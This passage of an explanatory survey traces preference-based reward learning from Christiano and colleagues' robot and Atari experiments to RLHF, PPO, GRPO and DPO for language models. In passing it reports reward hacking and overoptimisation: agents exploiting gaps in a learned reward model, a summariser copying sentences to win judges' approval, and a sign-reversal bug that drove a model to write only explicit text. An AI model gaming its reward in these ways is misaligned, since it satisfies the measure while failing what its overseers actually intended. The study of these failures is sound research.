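In a test with five volunteers and 400 comparisons, this method also learned to open a window faster than PEBBLE, which started without a guess. However, the volunteers saw each clip's total reward printed above it as a soft reference, so their answers were not independent of the reward that the agent was supposed to learn without seeing. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) replaces the human with a model that processes images and text. The model writes the basic reward, revises it during training, and compares the videos from which the correction is learned.

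Rewards and comparisons can also be combined without a reward model. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) predict preferences directly from the policy. If the policy gives one action a probability of 60% and another 20%, the simplest version of their formula predicts that a judge will prefer the first with probability 60/(60 + 20) = 75%. Training on the judge's answers therefore changes the policy itself. When the task supplies rewards, the program makes its own comparisons by checking which of two actions has the higher estimated value. On six simulated control tasks, this method matched or outperformed soft actor-critic, which PEBBLE is built on. On a small grid with randomness, it learned from comparisons alone and did better than methods with a reward model, although a program following the Bradley–Terry formula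 made those comparisons.

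## What the experiments with human comparisons found

Christiano and colleagues mostly tested their method on tasks that already had a reward. Agents trained with the method never saw that reward, but the researchers could use it afterwards to measure their performance. They trained agents on the true reward, on comparisons answered by people, and on *synthetic labels*, which are comparisons answered by a program that reads the true reward. They could then measure how much performance an agent loses by learning from synthetic labels instead of the true reward, and how much the results change when people answer the comparisons instead of the program.

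### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them, a jointed figure, such as a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant", has to move to the right. Two involve balancing pendulums, and in the last an arm has to keep its tip near a red dot.

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although their learning was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, even though the labels contain no information that the true reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually precedes high rewards, so it guides the agent earlier than the true reward would.

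Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful on every task except the ant, where they did clearly better. Judges had instructions to prioritize standing upright, which turned out to be good reward shaping. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped less.

Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the other curves are averages of five runs. An author gave the answers for two of the tasks because time was short. The hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule. The rewards were also easy to learn, because each was a quadratic function of the robot's positions and speeds, and the reward model received such quantities directly instead of extracting them from images.

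### Seven Atari games

Learning from pixels was a harder test. Christiano and colleagues used the same seven games as the 2013 DQN paper, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. As before, the results with human comparisons came from one run per game, while all other results were averages of three runs.

The agent did best in Pong and Beam Rider, where as few as 3,300 synthetic labels were enough for it to match or come close to an agent trained on the game score. (The paper also gives the numbers of synthetic labels for Atari as 350, 700 and 1,400, which look like a mistake carried over from the robot tasks.) In Seaquest and Q\*bert, the agent trained on synthetic labels eventually came near the same level, but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, it never reached that level, though it often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 points in Breakout, or 50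 with enough labels. In Breakout, DQN had averaged 401 points and the human tester 32.

In most games, training on human answers worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human answers gave about the same results as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues attributed the difference to mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and the uneven pace of the work, which could concentrate the answers on a narrow part of the game.

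Q\*bert was the clearest failure. The agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge.

In Enduro, human comparisons worked better than synthetic labels. The player in this driving game has to overtake other cars, which an agent exploring at random rarely manages to do. The policy-gradient agent therefore learned little from the score or from synthetic labels, which follow the score. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the score and reached about DQN's level. The scores of zero that Ibarz and colleagues later listed for the 2017 agent in Enduro must therefore come from runs with synthetic labels.

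### What the comparisons cost

Christiano and colleagues wrote that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. This is true of the main Atari runs, where the compared clips made up about 0.55% of the steps, but not of every run in the paper. They trained one Enduro agent for a different goal with roughly 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames. Those clips contain 65,000 steps, at least 1.6% of the total. For the backflip described below, the share is about 1%.

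The researchers also estimated the price of an Atari run. A day on a rented machine with 16 processor cores and one graphics processor cost about $25. Answering 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Since computing already cost nearly as much as labour, they argued that reducing the number of comparisons further would have diminishing returns. Their argument holds for tasks that an untrained person can judge in a few seconds. The estimate leaves out failed runs and the work of setting up the experiment.

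### Behaviours that had no reward

Results are easy to measure on tasks with a known reward, but those tasks can be solved without human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues therefore also trained three behaviours that had no existing reward, and answered the comparisons themselves.

The best known is a backflip by the simulated hopper. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip backwards, land upright and repeat. In that time it had accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. For comparison, OpenAI published a reward for the same trick that the researchers had spent two hours writing:

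$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,s)$$

Here $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ the height of the body, $p$ a measure of how strongly the motors push the joints in the direction they are already turning, and $s$ the speed of sliding backwards. Rotation multiplies everything else, so a robot that doesn't rotate gets no reward. The reward has no term for landing on the foot. The robot learned to flip with this reward, but OpenAI found this flip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

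The team that invented the method made the judgment about elegance themselves, based on two videos, and someone with more patience could presumably write a better formula. The time spent is more persuasive, because a person who knows what a backflip looks like could specify one in under an hour without working out which combination of speeds and heights produces it.

In the other two behaviours, a two-legged "cheetah" moved forward on one leg (trained with 800 comparisons), and a car in Enduro kept level with the other cars instead of passing them. The car stayed almost exactly even with them for much of each game, though changes in the background disrupted this. Keeping level conflicts with the game's score, so the agent can only have learned it from the comparisons.

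### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed design choices one at a time to find out which ones mattered, using 700 synthetic labels for the robot tasks and about 5,500 for the Atari games.

On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of 1.5-second clips gave much worse results for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. Very short clips saved the judges little time, because people needed a moment to understand what they were seeing. Beyond a certain length, judging time rose in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true. They estimated they had collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who ranked whole runs, in less than ten times as much human time.

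The researchers also tested whether comparisons were better than scores. They had the program report the true total reward of each clip and trained the reward model to predict that number. On the robot tasks comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that it was hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers clipped the rewards so that the model in effect predicted only their sign, neither was consistently better. The experiment can't show how much comparisons help with human judges, because people don't give scores with the perfect consistency of a program.

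Training the reward model only on comparisons collected at the start worked badly, because the agent went on to exploit what the model had not learned. The value of using several reward models is less certain. The variant with a single model also chose its clips at random, so the fair comparison is with the variant that used several models and chose clips at random. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues used only one model, and their agents still learned.

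### Adding demonstrations

When an agent plays badly, its clips are all bad in similar ways, so the judge's answers carry little information. Comparisons are also a slow way to communicate, at a few hundred bits an hour. Ibarz and colleagues tried to fix both problems by first showing the agent how a person plays.

The experiments left out Space Invaders, for which there were no demonstrations, and added three games in which exploration is hard: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. An expert tester had played each game three to nine times, producing 12 to 84 minutes of recorded play. The DQN-based agent first trained on these recordings alone. An extra loss pushed the value of the demonstrator's action at least 1 above the value of every other action. If the demonstrator moved left, and the network rated "left" at 3.0 and "fire" at 2.6, the gap of 0.4 was 0.6 too small, so training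 raised the first value and lowered the second. The recordings stayed in the replay memory permanently.

Training then ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, with up to 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of judging. Most runs used synthetic labels. When people judged the clips, they did so about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, so a full run took about ten days. In some runs the program also made comparisons by pairing early clips of the agent with demonstration clips and marking the demonstration as better.

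The table shows average scores with all these aids and synthetic labels. For comparison, it also shows the average scores of the demonstrator and of an agent that had the same demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
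| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations were decisive in four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Hero, extra comparisons did not help without demonstrations. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Using just a fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode of play, improved performance significantly. Overall, demonstrations roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

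The demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the demonstrator played worse than the trained agents and imitating that play held the agent back. In Breakout, the automatic comparisons hurt because they trained the reward model to favor the play of a demonstrator who never tunneled behind the wall.

Comparisons could also make an agent perform worse. In Private Eye, an agent that only imitated the demonstrator did much better than one that then learned from comparisons, unless the automatic comparisons were included. Rewards are so rare in this game that most pairs of clips contain none, and the judge can only rate the two clips as equal.

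The paper gives two different counts of the games in which combining imitation with human comparisons beat imitation alone. The abstract puts the number at seven of nine, while the results section reports every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and adds that in six games this was true under every condition. The published version has the same mismatch. The discussion may explain it, since it gives seven as the number for about 1,000 comparisons. If so, the combination could beat imitation in eight games and did so in seven with little feedback.

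The abstract also reports "strictly superhuman performance" in two games, Pong and Enduro. The comparison is with this demonstrator, who lost at Pong by eight points on average. The tester in the 2015 DQN paper won by nine, and the agent's winning margin of 19 is better than both.

The agent did worst relative to the true score on Seaquest, where it never learned to come up for air. Because the researchers hid the ends of games, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the agent made up for it by shooting more fish in the time it would have spent surfacing. Bringing divers to the surface earns far more than shooting fish, but comparisons are a poor way to convey how much more. A judge who sees 10 points against 11 gives the same answer as one who sees 10 against 100. The reward model can learn that 100 is much more than 11 only from other pairs that happen to connect the two.

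A reward model could be useful even if it predicted the answers poorly. In Enduro, the model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. Points in that game accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so the program often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because it scored a single point more. The model couldn't learn these tiny differences, but it learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the agent trained on it played well.

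Training on human comparisons worked better than training on synthetic labels only in Beam Rider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. This was partly because the human judges rewarded behavior that the score didn't reflect, which had helped in Enduro and with the ant in 2017 but hurt performance here. The judges also made mistakes in 5 to 10% of their answers. Tests with deliberately wrong labels showed that such mistakes matter little in most games but a good deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where success depends on a few rare events.

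Ibarz and colleagues couldn't get distributional learning, one of the improvements to DQN used in Rainbow, to train stably with a learned reward. Sharing weights between the agent and the reward model also made training unstable, even though both have to learn to process the same screens.

### Choosing which clips to compare

In 2017, choosing the clips on which the reward models disagreed most hurt performance on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped this method because they found it no better than choosing clips at random and it slowed the reward model's updates. In their work on PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues found that it helped a simulated four-legged robot but not on two simpler walking tasks.

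*OPRIDE* (2026) offers a reason. Suppose two actions lead to a dead end and have very uncertain immediate rewards, anywhere between −1 and 1, while two others lead to a good state and have immediate rewards known to be zero. A program that chooses comparisons by disagreement about rewards will choose the first two actions. The answer is useless, because a good agent would take neither. The method in *OPRIDE* instead chooses comparisons by disagreement about the long-run value of behaviour. This raised the score from 9.7 to 79.0 on a simulated peg-insertion task and from 18.2 to 78.5 on a sweeping task, but made almost no difference on a reaching task.

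*OPRIDE* also used human judges for Atari games. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game, and the agents learned only from stored play.

| Game | Best earlier method tested | *OPRIDE* |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.3 | 17.8 |
| Breakout | 154 | 257 |
| Q\*bert | 8,294 | 13,535 |
| Seaquest | 2,941 | 3,478 |
| Asterix | 357 | 427 |

These scores required at most 750 answers per game, and the Breakout score is far above the 20 to 50 points that agents reached in 2017. But the two set-ups are hard to compare, because an agent that learns from stored play depends heavily on the quality of that play, while the 2017 agents had to discover everything for themselves. The Asterix score is still poor compared with the 6,012 that DQN scored by learning from the game's own rewards.

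### From simulated robots to real ones

On six simulated manipulation tasks, as on the walking tasks, PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught new behaviours themselves, including a hopper backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for theirs, though nobody measured which flip was better. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to use both legs.

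All of these experiments took place in simulators, where experience is easy to collect. A physical robot can't practise for 70 hours to learn one trick, so recent work on real robots relies on stored data. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used recordings of a remotely controlled arm making 50 attempts at each of two tasks, lifting a banana and opening a drawer. Half the attempts succeeded. A person compared only five pairs of clips for the first task and ten for the second, and a program labelled another 2,000 to 3,000 pairs. The resulting policies did better than ones trained on the human answers alone, though there were only ten test attempts per task.

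Asking which clip is better works less well for longer tasks. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that serves toast. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People can't easily say which attempt is better overall, but they can say which was more hygienic and which was more careful. Judges in the study therefore named such qualities in their own words and compared the attempts on each one. For the toast task, they gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs of videos, using 41 different descriptions. Each answer took about half as long as a single overall judgement, because the judge watched the videos once and answered several questions.

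A single reward model learned to score an attempt on any quality described to it in words. The researchers then trained the policy to imitate all the stored attempts, good and bad, with their scores attached, and at test time they gave it high scores as the target. On four real tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, the new method's success rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. The advantage was less uniform in simulation. At rearranging objects, the new method succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 79% for the single-question method when it received as many answers, a difference within the margin of error. The new method was clearly ahead on a task that rewarded speed as well as accuracy.

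A reward model fitted to whole clips can also predict a clip's total reward correctly but get the rewards for individual steps wrong, and the agent trains on those individual rewards. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch badly damages learning. Their method updates the policy using the advantage of whole segments, and it outperformed existing methods on simulated robots.

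Comparisons can also come from sources other than a person watching pairs of videos. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) derives them from what a robot did before and after a person paused it and showed it what to do. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes how pairwise comparison has kept its format while the judge has changed from a person to a learned model or a simulated one. For instance, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) used a learned score in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* to choose between a robot's outputs according to how well its description of a movement matched the movement.

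Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, went furthest in this direction. They trained one general reward model on a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, and a program generated all the comparisons. It ranked successful attempts above failed ones, videos that matched the instruction above videos of other tasks, and videos played forwards above the same videos partly rewound. The model also learned to estimate how much of a task was complete. Without the comparisons, its ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar settings had a correlation of 0.31 with the correct order. Comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64.

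The researchers then used the model to train a real robot arm that initially succeeded at a task 20% of the time. After 45 minutes or less of practice, it succeeded 85% of the time. The reward model determined when each attempt had succeeded, and a person only had to put the objects back.

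## How the method moved from games to language models

Two years after the Atari experiments, an OpenAI group that included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). They reasoned that people often express complicated goals in words, so reward learning would have to work on language to be useful outside simulators.

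A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a short word or part of a longer one. The model generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. It is therefore already a policy of the kind that A2C and TRPO adjust, except that its actions are tokens instead of joystick moves.

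| | Atari, 2017 | Language models, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the last four screens | the prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | one of up to 18 joystick moves | one of 50,257 tokens (in GPT-2) |
| Episode | one continuous game | one answer |
| What the judge compares | two short clips from different situations | two or more answers to the same prompt |
| Reward model's output | a reward for every step | one reward for the whole answer |
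| Starting policy | random weights | a pretrained language model |
| Learning algorithm | A2C | PPO |

The preference formula is the same as for Atari, but it is easier to justify for language models. The two answers being compared start from the same prompt and are complete, so summed reward and regret rank them in the same order. Comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward, but this does no harm because each answer earns exactly one reward. Adding 5 to every reward therefore gives the model no reason to write longer or shorter answers.

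### Happy endings and copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million weights. In their simpler tasks, the model continued an excerpt of a few sentences from a book with about 24 tokens. Judges saw four continuations and picked the happiest or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. Offering four options made better use of the time each judge spent reading the excerpt.

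After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, judges preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices gave almost the same results. The researchers also trained a model for happiness using scores from a classifier that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Judges preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

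Summarising was harder. With 60,000 human labels, the model's summaries beat human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but these results were misleading because the model had learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. A simple program that copied the first three sentences did better, winning 55% of its comparisons with the trained model on Reddit and 60% on news.

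The instructions had told judges to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and judges could check a sentence's accuracy quickly by looking for it in the source. Copying did keep most summaries accurate: by the researchers' own count, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The learning method had worked, but the judges' choices did not reflect what the researchers wanted. When picking the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired judges only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

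A programming error caused a stranger failure by reversing the signs of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text natural. Reversing the reward alone would normally have led to gibberish, but with both reversed, the model learned to write fluent text that would get the lowest possible rating. Judges had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

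### Better labels for summaries

A year later, much of the same team tried again and worked more closely with the judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the judges detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. The judges then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the judges now chose between two summaries instead of four.

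The task was to summarise a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. The team collected 64,832 comparisons and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. Judges preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. Some of this gain came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which cover more. After a correction for length, the preference for them fell by about five percentage points, and judges still preferred the 6.7-billion-weight model's summaries about 65% of the time. Without further training, that model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on that task.

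The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time. Optimising the policy too strongly for predicted reward also made the summaries worse, a failure known as overoptimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward model with ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of the overlap between a summary and a human-written one. ROUGE scores matched judges' preferences on about 57% of pairs from models trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, for pairs from models trained on comparisons. Choosing summaries by ROUGE score also stopped improving quality much earlier than choosing them by the reward model's predicted preference.

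This work took far more labor and computation than the Atari runs, where 5,000 comparisons had taken about five hours. The judges spent thousands of hours, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. The team couldn't afford to have people write an equal amount of high-quality example summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how well imitation would have done with the same budget.

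### From summaries to instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to almost anything that OpenAI's customers typed. They describe RLHF as a technique that researchers first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. Their starting point was GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next token of internet text, which often continued a request when the user wanted it carried out. They trained it in three stages:

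1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the policy on the reward model's scores, using 31,000 further prompts.

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the whole set held at least 200,000 pairs. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team trained the reward model on them as separate examples, it overfitted after a single pass. Training on all the pairs from a prompt at once solved this.

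The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights. Judges preferred the largest to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. Part of the improvement came from the first stage, in which the model learned to imitate the contractors. InstructGPT won 73% of the time against the 175-billion-weight model whose training stopped after that stage, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added.

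People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the 40 contractors who had, so the model probably hadn't just learned those contractors' preferences. However, these people came from the same hiring companies. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

InstructGPT still accepted questions with false premises, gave long hedging answers to simple ones, and invented facts. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning.

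Another weakness came from the contractors' instructions. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers acknowledged that they had left the harder decision, when a model should refuse, to later work.

### What had to change

A Pong agent that plays at random still produces clips worth comparing, because the ball sometimes gets past one side or the other. Picking tokens at random would give judges nothing useful to compare, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹¹³ continuations of 24 tokens and almost all of them are gibberish. Training therefore has to start from a model that can already write. The reward model also starts from a pretrained network, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It still has to learn what judges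 like, but it can already process text. The Atari reward model had to learn both to recognise the ball and its role in the game from the same few thousand answers.

The Atari reward model scored every step, but a language reward model gives a single score to the finished answer. The policy-gradient method must then determine how much each token contributed to that score. This is fairly manageable because an answer is short compared with an Atari game and doesn't affect the next prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so the score counts in full for every token.

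Researchers went from collecting human judgments continuously to collecting them in batches. Ziegler and colleagues had followed the 2017 design, in which people judged the policy's latest output while it trained. This helped with summaries. Judges preferred the resulting model to one trained only on early comparisons, 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction and 64% according to its table of Reddit results. It made no difference on the story tasks. But because everything ran at once, a fault in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time the team noticed a careless judge, the reward model had sometimes already trained on that person's answers. Stiennon and colleagues followed Ziegler and colleagues' recommendation to collect a large batch, train the reward model, train the policy against the fixed reward model, and then collect another batch from the new policy.

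Ziegler and colleagues also tried to have the policy and the reward model share one network, so that each could benefit from what the other learned. This failed, as a similar attempt had with Atari games. The policy trained on two million answers and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, and no training schedule they tried worked for both.

### The penalty for drifting

Working in batches is risky, because the policy can move away from the kind of text that the judges saw. The 2017 agents had gone wrong in just this way when all their comparisons came from the start of training. With language models, researchers hold the policy back by charging it for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model it started as. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer, the aim is to maximise

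$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, π the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and β the price of drifting. In practice, the program subtracts the charge from each answer's reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The drift penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference model, and an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under that model loses 2.3β in reward. TRPO also limits a KL divergence, but it compares the policy with the version from just before each update, so many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea for the penalty from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue.

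Suppose a model can give only three answers to some prompt, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that does the rescaling.

| Answer | Reward | Original probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.2 |
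|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the point | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.03% |
| Adequate | 1 | 30% | 38% | 2% |
| Good | 2 | 10% | 34% | 98% |

With no penalty, the policy would give the third answer every time. At β = 1, it stops well short of that. The third answer has become 3.43 times as likely, so its reward minus the penalty is now 2 − log 3.43 = 0.77. The figure is the same for the other two answers, so shifting more probability among the three would not help.

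The penalty keeps some variety in the answers, as the entropy bonus does in A3C, and it keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably. In the story tasks, it also kept the text coherent, which the judges did not rate because they were rating only style. Without the penalty, a model rewarded by the review classifier began its continuations with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

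The restraint is still loose. For the happy continuations, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10. The logarithm of the ratio therefore averaged 10, which corresponds to an answer becoming about 22,000 times as likely as before.

### Doing without the critic

PPO training of this kind is hard to tune and keeps up to four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. In *Back to Basics: Revisiting REINFORCE Style Optimization for Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked how much of PPO is necessary for training language models.

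PPO uses clipping and a critic to guard against large, noisy updates, which are a danger for agents that start from random weights. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its gradients are less noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing it made no meaningful difference. The policy earned more reward when training relied less on the critic's estimates for unfinished answers. A plain policy gradient that used the actual reward of each finished answer beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their datasets and models.

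They then treated the whole answer as a single action, which reduces the problem to the one-decision game used earlier to derive the policy gradient. The method still needs a baseline to subtract, and one is easy to compute. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. This method, called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), dates from 2019. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each of the others has a baseline of ⅓ and an advantage of −⅓.

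*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a close relative called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It keeps PPO's clipped objective, but the advantage of answer $i$ now comes from its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) notes that the method saves memory because it has no separate value network. GRPO also moves the drift penalty from the reward to the loss.

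For the four answers above, GRPO's advantages are 1.73 for one answer and −0.58 for each of the other three. These are RLOO's advantages multiplied by a constant, so the two methods weigh answers within a group in the same proportions. The methods differ between groups because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group. If 8 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. When every answer earns the same reward, high or low, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

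DeepSeek used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 answers to each. The rewards still came from a learned model. The trained model solved 51.7% of MATH, a set of competition problems. When the researchers sampled many answers to a question, the most common answer was right more often than before training, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not rise. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, without improving its underlying ability.

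### Doing without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reward model and the reinforcement learning as well. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under the drift penalty. Ziegler and colleagues had used that formula in 2019 to check how close their training came to the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved it for the reward:

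$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. In the example with β = 1, the good answer's probability rose from 10% to 34% and the off-topic one's fell from 60% to 28%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.23 and −0.77, which differ by 2, the same as the difference in reward.

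The probabilities of a policy therefore already imply a reward for every answer, up to a constant for each prompt. A program can put this implied reward into the usual preference loss and train the policy on the comparisons directly. Write $h_w$ for the implied reward, $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, of the answer that the judge preferred, and $h_l$ for that of the other answer. The loss is then

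$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(h_w - h_l)}\right)$$

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards put in the wrong order. Without that weighting, the model could degenerate. The cancellation requires both answers to have the same prompt, so it would not have worked for the Atari clips, which started from different situations.

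In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well at summaries and single replies. It was also much simpler to run, since the model doesn't have to write anything during training. But the comparisons stay fixed while the policy changes, so training gives no information about how judges would rate the new policy's answers. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO, which draws new answers during training, beat DPO on every dataset and model they tried. *DeepSeekMath* reports a similar pattern for a different pair of methods. Training on fresh answers and training on the original model's answers worked about equally well at first, but fresh answers did better later. In the DPO and RLOO papers, the winner was the method the team was advocating, which is a reason for some caution about the size of each lead.

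### Scores from a program again

RLHF replaced the game score with a reward model because no program can score a summary or a backflip well. For some requests, though, a program can check the response by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or by running code against tests. Researchers call rewards based on such checks *verifiable rewards*. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training with them keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model. The survey calls this an improvement because it removes the need for human feedback, though that holds only for tasks where the result can be checked.

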